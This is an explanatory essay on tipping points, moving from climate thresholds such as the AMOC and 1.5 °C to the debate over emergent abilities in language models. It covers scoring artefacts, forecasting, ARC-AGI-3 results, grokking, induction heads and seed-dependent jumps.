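A simplified version shows why. Suppose each unit contributed costs a player $1, and each of the ten players loses $15 if the group falls short of the threshold. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 units and the others have contributed 149, the last player can spend $1 to save $15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 units. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The contributor spends $1 to save an expected 15 cents, so each player does better by holding back, even though the unit saves the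 group an expected $1.50.

If the range is w units wide, one more unit is worth 15/w dollars to the player who contributes it. Paying makes sense for that player only when

15/w > 1

or when w is less than 15. A range of 100 units and a range of 50 both lead to failure. Better science would therefore change behaviour only if it made the range quite narrow, and the published range for the AMOC is 6.6 °C wide.

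These results are compatible with the experiments that Lade and colleagues cite, in which people sharing a resource took less of it to avoid crossing an uncertain threshold. Those experiments bear on whether an uncertain threshold is better than none, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg compared an uncertain threshold with a known one. People may be most careful near a known threshold, less careful near an uncertain one, and least careful when they believe there is none.

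The games are weak grounds for leaving the confusion over 1.5 °C uncorrected, even if governments cooperate best when they all believe in the same threshold. The players were right about their threshold, and the experimenters imposed the loss immediately. A government that passes 1.5 °C will face no such penalty, and may conclude that the next limit is an empty threat too. Governments can also coordinate around an agreed number without mistaking it for a law of nature, as drivers do with a speed limit. Kopp and colleagues themselves regard precise targets as valuable milestones.

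None of these studies measured a real policy decision. The surveys recorded beliefs, concern and willingness to donate, usually just after people had read a short text, and the games involved modest sums and a few players. Real negotiations involve countries with very different wealth and emissions, whose governments answer to voters and meet again every year. Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested how tipping-point messages affect action, and they present several of their claims as hypotheses. They offer no evidence that "potential surprises" would work better.

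### The cost of a false alarm

Long-term warming is likely to pass 1.5 °C in the late 2020s or the 2030s, which will test the concern about credibility. Kopp told Grist that people may trust later warnings less if they think scientists called that temperature a tipping point and then see nothing happen. The evidence that Kopp and colleagues cite for this "false alarm effect" comes from studies of weather forecasts and tornado warnings. The comparison is loose, because people hear many forecasts and tornado warnings and can learn how often they are wrong, while passing 1.5 °C for the first time is a single event.

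Bayes' rule shows how a mistaken expectation could damage trust in climate scientists. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that the scientists are reliable and believes they have predicted a visible disaster at 1.5 °C. The listener puts the chance of seeing no disaster at 10% if the scientists are reliable and 90% if they are not. When no disaster appears, the odds that they are reliable fall from 4 to 4 × (0.1/0.9), or 0.44, which is a probability of 31%. If the listener had instead expected risk to grow with each tenth of a degree, an uneventful year at 1.5 °C would not have been surprising, and their trust would have stayed about the same. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how the loss of trust depends on what people thought the scientists had predicted.

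Even if a real threshold does lie at 1.5 °C, the public could still come to distrust warnings about it. Greenland's ice would take thousands of years to melt, so the first decades after crossing its threshold would look much like the decades before. People could mistake the delay for a false alarm just as the world became committed to several metres of sea-level rise. Anyone who states a threshold for an ice sheet therefore needs to state the timescale too.

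False alarms can also come from the data. Rietkerk, Haasnoot and van Vuuren (2026) took up this problem in *Warning for climate tipping without compromising credibility*. One of their examples is a system that gives the same warning signals as an AMOC near collapse, although its stable state only moves in a straight line as the forcing rises. An equation with this property is

dx/dt = (F − x)/(1 + x²)

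The only equilibrium is x = F, so the state follows the forcing and has no other equilibrium to tip into. Yet the recovery rate, 1/(1 + F²), falls from 1 to 0.2 as F rises from 0 to 2. With random disturbances of constant size, the variance would grow about fivefold.

Rietkerk and colleagues originally wrote that such false signals contradicted a claim by Boers and colleagues, and in July 2026 they published a correction withdrawing that remark. The two groups had meant different things by "linear". Boers and colleagues were writing about systems that are linear in their own state, such as

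dx/dt = −λ(x − F)

where the recovery rate λ never changes and no false signal of this kind arises. They agree that the signal can appear in the other kind of system and lead to false alarms. The correction therefore leaves the main point intact. A statement that the AMOC is recovering more slowly from disturbances could remain true even if no collapse followed, whereas a statement that it is nearing a tipping point would turn out to be wrong.

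## Emergent abilities in language models, and the argument that the jumps come from the measurement

Climate scientists disagree about whether rising variance means the AMOC is close to a threshold, and AI researchers have a similar dispute about test scores. In 2022, a group based mainly at Google reported that language models gain some abilities suddenly once they are large enough. A year later, three Stanford researchers argued that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Their argument explains much of the suddenness, but scores are still hard to predict.

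### Abilities that small models seemed to lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores for such an ability stay near random guessing until training compute reaches some critical scale, then rise well above it. Because the scores are flat at first, extending the trend from smaller models would not predict the rise.

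They collected examples from earlier studies of several model families. A family is a series of models that one developer builds in much the same way at different sizes. Developers usually give the size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. These are some of the scales at which abilities first appeared:

| Ability | Family | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
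| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Gaining from step-by-step working on maths word problems | LaMDA (Google) | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

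The result in the last row worried people most, because experts had misread the earlier failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test at any size, and its developers suspected its basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM, a much larger model with the same general design, then scored well above chance, mostly because of its size.

If useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones might too. Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content among the risks that could emerge in future models. A developer who found that a small model can't help with something dangerous would then learn little about whether a larger one could.

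"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" does not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion had not, despite using less compute. Better training data may explain this. The threshold also depends on the method used. When researchers trained LaMDA models to write out their working, the technique began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 3,500 times less compute than GPT-3 needed for four- and five-digit sums without it. A critical scale for an ability, like a critical level of deforestation for the Amazon, therefore holds only under stated background conditions.

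### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offered a different explanation. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or digits. The argument runs as follows:

1. As the number of parameters N grows, the average loss per token falls smoothly. For illustration, suppose it follows a power law, (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative.
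2. The probability p that the model gives to the right token is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. The tester counts an answer as correct only if all L of its tokens are right. If errors are independent, the score is about p^L.

For an answer with ten tokens, or a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right (p) | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right (p¹⁰) |
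|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer mistakes per answer, but its score rises by only 11 percentage points. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two mistakes but adds 79 points. The middle column, which is close to what researchers call token edit distance, shows that most of the improvement came in the first stage. Someone who looked only at the last column would think the model had learned the task in the second stage.

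Small tests make the curve look flatter still. At p = 0.5, the model gets about one answer in a thousand completely right. With 100 questions, it has a 90% chance of scoring exactly zero, and the researcher will probably record the ability as absent. The researcher would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. Testing too few large models also makes the change look more abrupt, because a steep part of the curve with no points on it looks like a vertical step.

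The choice of measurement could explain a large jump in scores on three-digit addition. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give scores from an earlier study of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. They call the contrast with the smooth fall in loss striking.

But if the score is p^L, its logarithm is −L times the loss per token. Between the two smaller models, the logarithm went from −4.61 to −2.53, so the loss must have fallen by 45% while the size roughly doubled. Continuing the same power law to 175 billion parameters gives a logarithm of −0.335, or a score of about 72%, compared with the real score of 80%. The answer's length cancels out, so this calculation doesn't depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens.

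A forecaster with only the two weaker results could therefore have come fairly close. But this is one well-known case, worked out afterwards, and the forecast depends heavily on the lowest score. It would be 81% if the smallest model's true rate were 0.5%, and 63% if that rate were 1.5%. Telling those rates apart takes a thousand questions or more.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues began with the GPT-3 family because the public could query those models. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. On longer answers, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump as model size increased. When the researchers instead counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved much more steadily with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact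 match. Those scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as predicted by p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" surveyed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, because most of the other models with reported emergent abilities were not open to outside queries. If abilities really jump, the jump should appear under any reasonable measure. The survey found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 measures. Two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. The 92% is hard to interpret without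 knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two measures.

Because LaMDA's outputs were available, they also rescored tasks on which it showed a jump in multiple-choice grade. They used the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. However, Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this sample, and note that one of them showed no jump under the original measure either.

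For the last test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly. These experiments prove that a measure can produce a jump by itself, but not that measures produced the jumps in language models, so the arithmetic results matter more.

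Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that large language models cannot have such abilities. Stanford's own AI institute, HAI, left out the "some" when it titled its 2023 article about the research *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. As with the coral announcement, a reader of the headline would have come away with a stronger claim than the research supports.

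### A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong

The Stanford argument shows that a score can jump without a jump in the model, but it doesn't show that the score is misleading. Someone who uses a model to add up invoices needs the whole total to be right, so a model that usually gets nine digits out of ten is no use to them. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If a model answers 2724, token edit distance treats the answer as nearly right because only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

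Many dangerous tasks require a series of steps to succeed. Suppose that breaking into a computer network takes ten steps and a model can't recover from a mistake. At 80% reliability per step, it succeeds about one time in nine. At 95%, it succeeds more often than not. A gradual improvement in the underlying skill has turned an occasional threat into a routine one. Real models can sometimes notice and correct their errors, so multiplying the per-step probabilities gives only a rough guide.

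Whether such a change is abrupt also depends on whether it is measured against compute or time. Researchers plot these curves against the logarithm of compute, where a smooth rise may cover a factor of ten or more. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows the compute used for notable models growing about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. At that pace, the 13-fold increase that raised three-digit addition from 8% to 80% would take around 16 months. That rise is gradual on the graph, but it would be sudden for a government that needs two years to pass a law.

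Berti and colleagues also dispute the evidence that the jumps vanish. They point out that when the 2023 paper used more test data to show accuracy rising smoothly, it switched to a logarithmic vertical axis, on which going from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as going from 1% to 10%. This is a fair objection to the paper's statement that the jumps "evaporate". It is less damaging to the claim about prediction, because researchers can still extend a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

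The formula used to search BIG-Bench for jumps divides the total change in score by the typical change from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues consider its cut-off of 100 too strict and suggest that values from 20 to 100 might reasonably count. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. Most people would see a jump, but the formula gives only (90 − 5)/10, or 8.5. This is below even the looser cut-off of 20, which suggests that the formula detects jumps poorly when there are only a few models.

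Their most direct counterexamples are tasks that jumped even under measures giving partial credit: modular arithmetic, identifying chemical elements, translating French into English and transcribing phonetic symbols. The translation result is weaker evidence because it used BLEU, which scores runs of words shared with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that BLEU itself changes abruptly, since it can fall to zero if no run of four words matches. The other cases are harder to dismiss, and some jumps during training persist even when researchers measure loss directly.

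According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed two public collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But these collections mix models with different designs and training data. If each design had its own threshold, pooling the models would make separate jumps look like a gradual slope, as can happen when data are pooled from coral reefs that die at different temperatures.

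Some philosophers and complexity scientists think the dispute over measures is irrelevant. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that abilities are emergent because they come from interactions among many simple units and can't be reduced to what each unit does. In that sense, an ability could be emergent even if it improved smoothly. This use of the word is reasonable and closer to its meaning in physics, but it doesn't help someone who wants advance notice of a dangerous ability.

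### Why smooth loss does not predict the answers

The 2023 paper described emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable. Changing the measure often removes the sharpness, but the unpredictability has been harder to remove. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined the reasons in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

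To score a multiple-choice question, a tester starts with the probability the model gives the right answer among everything it could write. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If the right option has the highest probability, the tester marks the question correct.

For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the result at each stage correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On one science benchmark, the logarithm of the starting probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. After the tester discarded everything but the answer options, this was true of only 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

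Most of the difficulty in predicting multiple-choice accuracy comes from the wrong options, because the probability a model gives the right answer doesn't by itself determine whether the model chooses it. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it gives each of the others 0.2, but wrongly if it gives one of them 0.6.

A larger model can get worse at a question while its loss improves. Imagine that a small model gives the right option a probability of 1%, the best wrong option 0.5%, and nearly all the rest to text that isn't one of the options. A larger model has learned that both options are plausible, and gives them 2% and 3%. Its loss on the right option has fallen from 4.6 to 3.9, but it now picks the wrong one. In the real data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, but for any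 given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

This complicates the earlier paper's advice to use continuous measures such as the Brier score for forecasting. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and it did almost nothing to restore the link with compute. A curve without jumps can therefore still be hard to extrapolate. Averaging over many questions doesn't help either, because a shift in probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them was close to winning. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest modelling each wrong option on each question separately, but they had not shown that this would work. Their largest models had 13 billion parameters, so the results may not fully apply to today's systems.

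### Forecasting scores in 2026

Most forecasters still use two stages. They predict loss from compute, then convert loss into a score with an S-shaped curve, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) writes as

score ≈ a · σ(b(loss − l₀)) + c

where σ is the standard S-shaped function, rising from 0 to 1, and a, b, c and l₀ are constants fitted to past results. The weakness is that the constants belong to one kind of model and one benchmark, and don't transfer to others. If every available model is still on the flat part of the curve, the data also say very little about where the steep part begins.

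*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Accuracy improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and falls on a few, so no single formula fits them all. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curve. But a low average can hide the cases that matter most for safety. If the network missed a 60-point jump on one task, the average error would rise by only 0.9 points.

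In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about individual tasks. They cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and conclude that better measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. They do rely on the regularity that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even when they differ in size or design. A developer can therefore use loss to judge that two models are about equally capable before anyone knows what either can do.

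They also found that some irregularity comes from careless training. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with different settings, such as how fast each model learns. They saw no smooth relation between scale and loss when they tried 4 settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a badly tuned small model can make the improvement with scale look more sudden than it is.

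In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked the easier question of how good the best models get for a given amount of compute. Using about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, they fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks that 98% of the models should fall below. On four of the benchmarks, only 0 to 4% of the models from the next few months were above the curve, which is encouraging for planning. However, they tested the curves only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, and the worry about emergence concerns models larger than any yet built.

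The clearest exception was a set of hard mathematics problems. The best models with 13 billion parameters reached about 3% at the start of the period and 94% by the end. Training methods had improved while model size stayed the same, so a forecast based on size alone would have missed almost the whole rise.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

A recent jump in scores is steeper than any in the 2022 paper. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. Humans could solve every game, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By 17 November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%.

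That figure depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On ARC Prize's standard harness, the same model scored 70.3%, according to figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on an adapted one. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

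OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure and said that the model "saturates" the test. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overcorrected. The adapted harness accounts for 37 points of that score, but without it the model still rose from the March level of under 1% to 62.7%. Both set-ups are legitimate. Using the same harness for every model makes them comparable, and giving a model good tools shows what it can do in practice.

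The results for other recent models look like a textbook case of emergence:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (older puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 91.3% | 97.46% |
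| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 100% |

Scores on the older test, in which the model infers a rule from a few examples, are spread fairly evenly from 57 to 96%, while no score on the newer test falls between 6 and 97%. Part of this gap comes from the harness. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports only 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard version, so some models do score in between.

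The design of the test probably widens the gap too. Its makers ran up to a million random moves through the games to make sure that nobody could pass any level except the introductory one by luck. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who misunderstands the early levels is unlikely to pass the later ones. A model that half understands a game may therefore score almost nothing. But the best of the low scores is 34 times the worst, a larger ratio than that between 5.81% and 100%. Those differences might reflect real progress that barely changes the headline score, or just luck on a few levels.

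This evidence can't settle whether the ability is emergent in the sense that Wei and colleagues defined. Their definition compares smaller models with larger ones, which is informative only if little else differs between them. The models in the table come from seven companies that used different data, designs and training methods. Developers also changed far more than the amount of compute in the eight months between March and November.

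For years, larger models made little progress on the first ARC test. Scores then rose quickly when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest models without that kind of reasoning still did poorly on the test in March 2026, despite being far larger than their predecessors. A graph of the best score by year would therefore show a jump caused by the new method.

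Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this happened with the two older tests, partly because a Google model used the puzzles' internal numbering of colours, which was not in the prompt. Such training can produce a rapid rise in scores at any scale.

To find out whether the ability itself jumps with scale, a developer would have to train one family of models on the same data at many closely spaced sizes, run them on the same harness, and record partial progress in each game as well as wins. If partial progress rose steadily while wins jumped, the Stanford explanation would fit. Without such records, someone who saw only the scores of under 1% in March had no good way to tell whether success was eight months or many years away.

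## Jumps in AI training that remain when the measure is changed

If a jump in test scores comes only from all-or-nothing scoring, it should disappear when researchers give partial credit. In several experiments, the jump remained. Most of these experiments used small models and tested narrow skills, and in some of them the results depended on chance as well as model size.

### A bend at the same loss

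Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against loss instead of size or compute. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens each and tested copies saved during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

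On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were the MMLU exam questions, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and maths word problems in English and Chinese. Scores on these stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The researchers rescored the two exam sets using the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which both give partial credit, and performance still stayed flat before improving.

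The Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5 (lower is better), while a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, although it knows no more. In Du and colleagues' data, the Brier score fell before the bend, but it was no better than 0.75 until loss fell below 2.2. They suspect that some of the smooth curves in the Stanford paper show the same effect, because by their reckoning only the largest model there beat chance.

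They did not rescore the maths problems, which earn credit only for an exactly right answer, so the Stanford explanation could still account for the bend in those two tests.

### From loss to compute

A threshold in loss does not translate into a single threshold in compute. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the lowest loss that larger models could reach and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears at loss η, it appears at the size

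N = N₀/(η − L∞)^(1/α)

This explains how an ability can seem to need a large model, but the formula holds only for that amount of text. Du and colleagues' models with 1.5 billion parameters stayed near chance on the four harder tests when trained on up to 500 billion tokens, while the one trained on 3 trillion tokens passed the point where scores begin to rise. When the researchers plotted scores against compute, the curves for the three model sizes no longer lined up on most tests.

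Small errors in the loss threshold also become large errors in the estimated model size. Suppose α is 0.1 and we think the threshold is 0.5 above L∞. If it is really 0.45 above, the model needs about 2.9 times as many parameters as we estimated (0.9⁻¹⁰). A loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't apply to other developers' models either, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

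Scores also rose gradually, rather than jumping, once loss fell below 2.2, but a forecaster who had only models with a higher loss would have had no warning of the change in trend.

### Grokking: a slow build-up under a sudden change

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks sometimes memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get the new ones right. They called this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered such a network to see what happened during the delay.

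In one experiment, a neural network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 made 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, but did badly on the rest until about the 10,000th pass through the training data (an epoch), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Its loss on the unseen pairs, which gives partial credit, also dropped suddenly, so the jump remains under that measure.

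The trained network treats the numbers as positions on a clock face with 113 hours. Adding b to a means turning the hand by b more hours, and the wrap-around takes care of the remainder. The network then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 when c is right. With one value of k, two wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds up the results for five values of k, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

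Once the researchers knew the method, they looked for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They deleted the five clock components and measured how much worse the network did on the pairs it had memorised. The damage grew steadily from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, so the network was relying more and more on the clock, although its ordinary scores hardly changed. The jump came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters, and the clock method needs smaller parameters than memorising does.

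A sudden change in behaviour can follow thousands of epochs of gradual change inside a network. The gradual change would be more useful as a warning if researchers could measure it without knowing its outcome. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, notes that researchers typically work out the finished mechanism first and then look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues write that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

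Grokking also depends on conditions that are unusual in language models. In this task, it did not happen without weight decay or something similar, and with enough training data the network learned the seen and unseen pairs at the same time. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that language models' internal representations of numbers develop smoothly from the start of training, probably because the models are continually trained on new text instead of memorising a fixed set. But a hidden build-up can happen without repetition. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks that saw their data only once gradually developed useful internal features and then mastered the task suddenly.

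*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. For most grammatical rules, the gap between these probabilities widened during the same part of training in which accuracy rose. The model improved on different rules at different times while its overall loss fell smoothly, so the loss did not show when it would learn any particular rule.

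### Induction heads: the mechanism can be sudden too

Language models also acquire a much more general skill abruptly. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks whose "attention heads" determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that work together to continue repeated text. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the pair finds what followed "Mrs" last time and makes "Dursley" more likely. The researchers call the second head an induction head.

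"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured how much a model benefits from more preceding text by comparing its average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15, meaning the typical probability the model gave the right token was at most 16% higher at the 500th token. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to roughly 0.4, or 49% higher, and then stayed there. This happened in models of many sizes. The scoring cannot explain the rise, because loss gives partial credit for every token.

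Unlike the clock mechanism, the induction heads themselves formed abruptly in the same window, so they don't support the claim that a smooth change always underlies a jump. How abrupt the change looks also depends on how training is measured. The window was only 1 or 2% of a large model's training, but the total text the model had read doubled during it.

In small models, the heads clearly caused the improvement. One-layer models, which cannot build the pair, improved little unless the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough. Removing the heads from small trained models took away much of the benefit. For large models, the only evidence was that the two changes coincided, and the researchers sometimes had just 15 saved copies of a model to compare. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also supports the causal explanation in small models.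 It traced the drop in loss to three of the 19 quantities that described the network, which together make up an induction head.

### Two hundred runs at each size

Most graphs of ability against scale show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models at each size, differing only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

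At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one of models that had not. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. The average score and the share of models above 20% accuracy rose much more gradually, except for one sharp improvement between two and three layers.

A made-up example shows how averages and single runs can look so different. Suppose models score 90% if they learn the method and 5% if they don't, and larger models are more likely to learn it. Developers A and B each train one model at every size.

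| Relative size | Chance of learning the method | Average score of many runs | Most common score | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 8 | 60% | 56% | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| 16 | 80% | 73% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 32 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both developers would report that the ability emerges suddenly, but B would report a critical size four times as large as A's. With these odds, about 55% of developers would see a single jump, and only 21% would see it between sizes 4 and 8, where the most common score changes. Another 44% would see the score rise and later fall back. The jumps are real, because each model either has the method or lacks it, but no fixed size separates models that have it from models that don't.

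The ten NASA simulations of the Atlantic circulation split in much the same way, with eight strong runs and two collapsed ones. Their average would not match the circulation in any of them.

Zhao and colleagues did find a kind of threshold. None of the smallest models handled the longer numbers, and the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Most runs at that size still failed. The smallest model that can learn a task may therefore be much smaller than the one in which researchers first notice the ability.

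The researchers also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer, to check that the clusters did not come from exact-match scoring, and the clusters remained. This measure is continuous, but it depends entirely on the worst digit, so an answer with one bad digit scores poorly even if the rest is right. Their test on language models is better in this respect because it used ordinary loss.

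Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so researchers started with the open Qwen2.5 models. They reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then retrained the models on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, models with half a billion parameters split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at 25% or more. The models also formed separate clusters when measured by loss. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same mixture scored around chance or better.

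With four options, however, random guessing scores 25%. Much of the difference between the groups came from whether a model had learned to answer with one of the letters, which doesn't require knowing law or medicine.

Larger models are not always more alike, either. In another experiment, models turned statements into questions after seeing examples consistent with two different rules. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model could correctly move the main verb's "does" to the front, or wrongly move "doesn't" because it comes first. Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the extra layers made the models follow a rule more consistently, but not always the right one.

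### When the ability arrives

The seed also affects when a model learns a skill. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined saved copies of the Pythia models, a public family of models for studying training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten seeds for each size.

One task was to finish a string of numbers that the model had just seen in full. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten seeds learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The models that learned it did so at widely different points in training, with larger models learning earlier on average. The probability of the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Similar jumps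 occurred when models continued a numbered list or worked out which of two people a sentence was about to name.

To test what had changed, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first copy that could do the task and inserted them into the copy before it, leaving its parameters alone. An attention pattern is the set of weights a head gives to earlier tokens. The earlier copy recovered most of the missing performance. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because it shows that the earlier copy could already do much of the rest of the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same example, so the recovery probably looks somewhat better than it would on a new one.

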